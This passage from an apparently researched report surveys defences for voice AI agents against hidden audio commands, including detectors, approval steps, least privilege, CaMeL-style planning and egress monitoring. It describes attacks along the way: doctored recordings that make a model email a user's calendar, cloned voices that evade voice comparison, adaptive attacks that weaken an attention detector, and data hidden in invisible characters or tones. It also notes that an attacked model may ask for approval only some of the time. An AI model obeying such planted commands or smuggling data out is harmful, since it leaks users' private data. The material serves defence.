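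How often CADV wrongly blocks harmless requests depends on the background noise. Liu and colleagues mixed 200 harmless requests with noise recorded in each of six settings. CADV blocked none of them in a station, 0.5% in street traffic, 1% on a bus, 1.5% in a park, 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in an office meeting where several people were talking. CADV treats meaningful words in a different voice as an attack, and other people's conversation fits that description. A meeting assistant, which is among the products most exposed to strangers' voices, would therefore have the most harmless requests blocked.

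CADV assumes that the attacker sounds different from the user. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it accepts a replayed recording or AI clone of the user's voice, because the two tracks then seem to come from one person. The method also has nothing to compare if the false command arrives while the user is silent, and an AudioHijack recording need not contain a second voice.

Liveness checks, which try to distinguish a living speaker from a loudspeaker, could catch some replayed voices. Many need extra hardware, such as radar or a magnetic sensor, or recordings collected from the owner in advance. They would be little use in an online meeting, where every legitimate voice reaches the assistant as a digital signal.

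### Warnings and checks inside the model

The simplest defence is to warn the model in its prompt. Chen and colleagues explicitly warned Voxtral-Mini about hidden instructions and gave it examples of clean and doctored inputs. The attack's success rate fell by less than 7 percentage points, except when the aim was to make the model refuse a request or pass on a malicious link. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-Omni-Flash, two kinds of prompt warning reduced live attacks somewhat, but less than CADV did. They note that a warning takes effect only after the model has processed the mixed audio.

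Chen and colleagues then had the model compare its own response with the user's original request and report any mismatch. This caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless responses. It did better with openly harmful responses, but missed nearly all attacks that made the model refuse or claim it could not process the sound, because a polite refusal does not look malicious.

Attacks are probably rare, so even with a false positive rate of 4%, most of the self-check's alarms would be false. If one recording in 1,000 were doctored (an invented figure), 100,000 recordings would include 100 attacks. The self-check would catch 28 of them and also flag 3,996 harmless recordings, so only about one alarm in 144 would be real. Anyone who had to review these alarms would soon stop taking them seriously.

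The best result from a defence inside a model came from a detector that compares the model's attention to the recording with its attention to the user's request. Attention is the weight a model gives to each part of its input while it writes. The detector had a precision of 0.98 (98% of the recordings it flagged were attacks) and a recall of 0.93 (it flagged 93% of the attacks).

When the attacker expected the detector, the detector's precision fell to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69, while the attack's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and doctored recordings, the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of clean recordings at first and about 8% against this attacker. Running such a detector requires access to the model's internals, so developers who rent a model have to rely on the provider to run it.

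Training is more promising for handling other people's voices. Models trained on examples became much better at staying silent after a bystander's order, though nobody in those tests was trying to deceive them. Wang and colleagues also describe guard models, such as AudioGuard, which screen sound for harmful content. These add delay and are poorly suited to detecting hidden commands, because a request to email a calendar contains no harmful content.

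### Limiting what an accepted order can do

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats prompt injection as a way around authorisation. The harm occurs when someone without authority gets a tool to run, whatever words they used. Filtering the input without limiting what the agent can do therefore addresses only the symptom. The paper adds that such limits are also incomplete if the system does not track which untrusted content influenced a decision.

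The simplest limit is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. For example, an agent that summarises recordings does not need to send email. MiniScope, another method in Wang and colleagues' survey, works out how the permissions behind an agent's tool calls relate and grants only those the task requires. For voice agents, the best evidence comes from Li and colleagues, whose simulated help desks stopped leaking customer data once the agent could query records but not read them. Least privilege takes engineering work and leaves the agent with fewer features. It also helps little when the task itself needs a dangerous tool, as when an assistant sends messages for its owner.

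Permissions for particular people are harder to enforce in a shared room. In *μ-Bench*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested voice agents with simulated groups of people who had different goals and permissions. They note that tool frameworks accept whatever requester the agent names, without independently checking who spoke. If the agent attributes a child's request to a parent, the permission system approves it. Success rates were 11 to 24 percentage points lower when the researchers counted only tasks completed without an unauthorised or misattributed tool call. A separate component, not the model, should therefore give the permission check its evidence about who spoke.

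Several research designs try to stop untrusted content from redirecting an agent that does have powerful tools. Wang and colleagues summarise them as follows.

| Design | How it limits a false order |
|---|---|
| StruQ | Trains the model to keep trusted instructions separate from untrusted data |
| CaMeL | Derives the steps and the movement of data from the user's request, and restricts what each tool call may do |
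| IPIGuard | Plans the tool calls before the agent reads untrusted content, and holds it to the plan |
| Task Shield | Checks whether each instruction and tool call serves the user's goal |
| VIGIL | Lets the agent reason freely, but checks an action against the user's intent before running it |

Researchers developed and tested all five for agents that work with text. Such controls rarely take the speaker into account, so the results may not carry over to a voice agent.

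#### How a design like CaMeL could handle a poisoned recording

Suppose a user types a request to summarise a meeting recording and email the summary to a colleague, Dana. An attacker has doctored the recording so that the model tries to send the user's calendar to an outsider. A system built on CaMeL's principle could respond like this:

1. It works out the steps from the typed request alone, before any model processes the recording. The steps are to summarise the recording and to send the result to Dana.
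2. A model without tools summarises the recording. The system labels everything this model writes as untrusted data.
3. The doctored sound has its effect, and the model writes an order to read the calendar and email it. The order is now just text inside the summary. The plan contains no calendar step, so nothing opens the calendar.
4. Before the email goes out, the system checks the tool call. The recipient has to come from the user's request, so an address that appears only in the recording cannot replace Dana's.
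5. Dana receives a summary with a strange sentence in it.

The attacker does not get the calendar, even though the attack on the model worked. But the summary could still contain false statements or a malicious link, because the system cannot verify what was said in the meeting.

This protection is weaker when the recording is supposed to determine what happens. If the user asks the assistant to send all participants their action points, the recipients and messages have to come from the meeting, so the system has to ask the user or refuse. Products that turn conversations into tasks face this problem all the time. Spoken requests are also much harder to protect than typed ones, because a hidden voice could get into the request the system uses to make its plan.

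An agent's memory needs similar treatment, so that the agent does not later mistake what an unknown voice said for the owner's wish. A method called PPMF records where each memory came from and keeps that record separate from the summaries the agent rewrites over time. It then restricts risky tool calls that rely on memories from untrusted sources. Wang and colleagues found that this kind of protection has also had little testing with audio.

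### Approval away from the microphone

An attacker who can put sound into a conversation can also supply a spoken "yes", as earlier tests on an Amazon Echo showed. Xu and colleagues mention Yuma Voice AI, which documents customer-service workflows that get a caller's verbal confirmation before changing an address or issuing a refund. This is a sensible guard against mishearing but weak protection against another voice on the line. Requiring a tap on an unlocked phone is stronger, because an attacker can't do that with sound alone.

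The software that runs the tools should ask for approval, rather than the model, because the model may ask only some of the time, as Voxtral-Mini did in the calendar test. *ClawGuard* (2026) checks every tool call outside the model against a set of rules and holds ambiguous calls until the user decides. If the user refuses or does not answer in time, the call fails and the system logs it. An attacker therefore cannot get a held call through while the user is asleep or out of the room.

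The approval screen should show the actual recipient and content of the tool call. A description written by the model could be part of the attack, since AudioHijack works by controlling what the model writes.

Asking users to confirm actions takes away some of the convenience that makes people use their voice. A driver or someone with their hands full can't easily tap a screen, and a person who can't see the screen needs another method, such as a button. People who get too many requests will probably start approving them without reading them. Developers therefore have to choose which actions need approval.

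Suppose someone makes 40 requests a day during meetings, and four of them send private data or change who has access to something. Asking the user to approve every request would cause 40 interruptions. Asking only when a detector like CADV raised an alarm would cause about 14, given its 35% false positive rate, and any attack the detector missed would go through unchecked. Asking only about the four risky requests would cause four interruptions and cover the actions an attacker is most likely to want. For the other 36, an occasional mistake may be less of a problem than asking every time.

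When CADV is unsure, Liu and colleagues suggest asking a spoken question, such as whether the user really gave the order. They consider the resulting burden on users more than negligible. Asking is reasonable for small matters such as changing the music, where a wrong answer does little harm.

### Controlling outgoing data

The calendar email and the Doubao phone's location link both went to destinations the attacker had chosen. A list of approved destinations would stop such leaks, and the owner would need only one extra step when writing to someone new. Companies can also scan outgoing messages for passwords and other recognisable secrets.

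Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, explains why this does not stop every leak. A message to an approved destination can carry data hidden from readers and scanners, for example in invisible text characters or inaudible tones in an audio file. An attacker who can read that destination, such as a shared chat channel, could recover the data.

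Metere proposes a single checkpoint for everything an agent sends. It removes invisible characters, standardises formatting and limits how much hidden data could reach each destination over time. It passes images and audio unchanged only if they carry a digital signature from a trusted source, and otherwise degrades them enough to destroy hidden data. This avoids having to distinguish genuine speech from disguised data, which Metere considers impractical.

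Against 15 hiding methods, the checkpoint reduced the hidden capacity to zero for every kind except the overall brightness of images. Metere, who works for the company Enclawed, designed both the defence and the attacks, so a test by outsiders would be stronger evidence. The system can also delay or reword messages, and it would alter a voice agent's own synthetic speech if the speech software did not sign it. For most voice products, the list of approved destinations should come well before this level of protection, because an attacker who can send a calendar to a new address has no reason to hide it.

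### Who is responsible for these checks?

Companies leave much of this work to developers. In its reply about AudioHijack, Microsoft pointed to protection that developers can add, and OpenAI's voice design leaves permissions to the developer's application. Someone who connects a voice model to an email account therefore can't assume that the model's provider has added an approval step.

Home devices have differed in whether they require an unlocked phone, a PIN or only a spoken "yes" before a sensitive action. A newly connected lock or app can have its own rules, so owners should check the settings for each device.

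### An order of priorities

For people who build voice agents, the measures that work whatever route a command takes should come first:

1. Remove tools and data that the product can do without. Where it needs private records, let the agent query them instead of reading them.
2. Allow outgoing messages only to destinations the owner has approved.
3. Require approval on an unlocked screen, or with a physical button, for anything that sends private data, changes a password, opens a lock or lets a new device join a network.
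4. Give models that process recordings no tools of their own, and plan the task before they start.
5. Keep a log of every tool call with the sound or transcript that led to it. Li and colleagues recommend such logs for audits, and they also help trace a false order that got through.
6. Add detectors that suit the product, such as ultrasound detection on phones and speakers. Compare voices in quiet places, and use an alarm to trigger a question instead of a refusal.

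Builders should test each of these defences against an attacker who knows about it. WaveGuard's simple distortions and the attention detector both did much worse in such tests than in earlier ones.

Users have less control, but what they connect to an assistant matters more than anything they can do about sound:

1. Disconnect accounts the assistant doesn't need, starting with work email and password managers.
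2. Switch off voice control of locks, purchases and Wi-Fi settings, or require an unlocked phone for them.
3. Open recordings from strangers in an assistant that has no access to email, calendars or files.
4. Mute the microphone when leaving a smart speaker alone with visitors.
5. Refuse any approval request that appears for no obvious reason, and then check the assistant's log. It may be a glitch, but it may also be the only visible sign of an attack.
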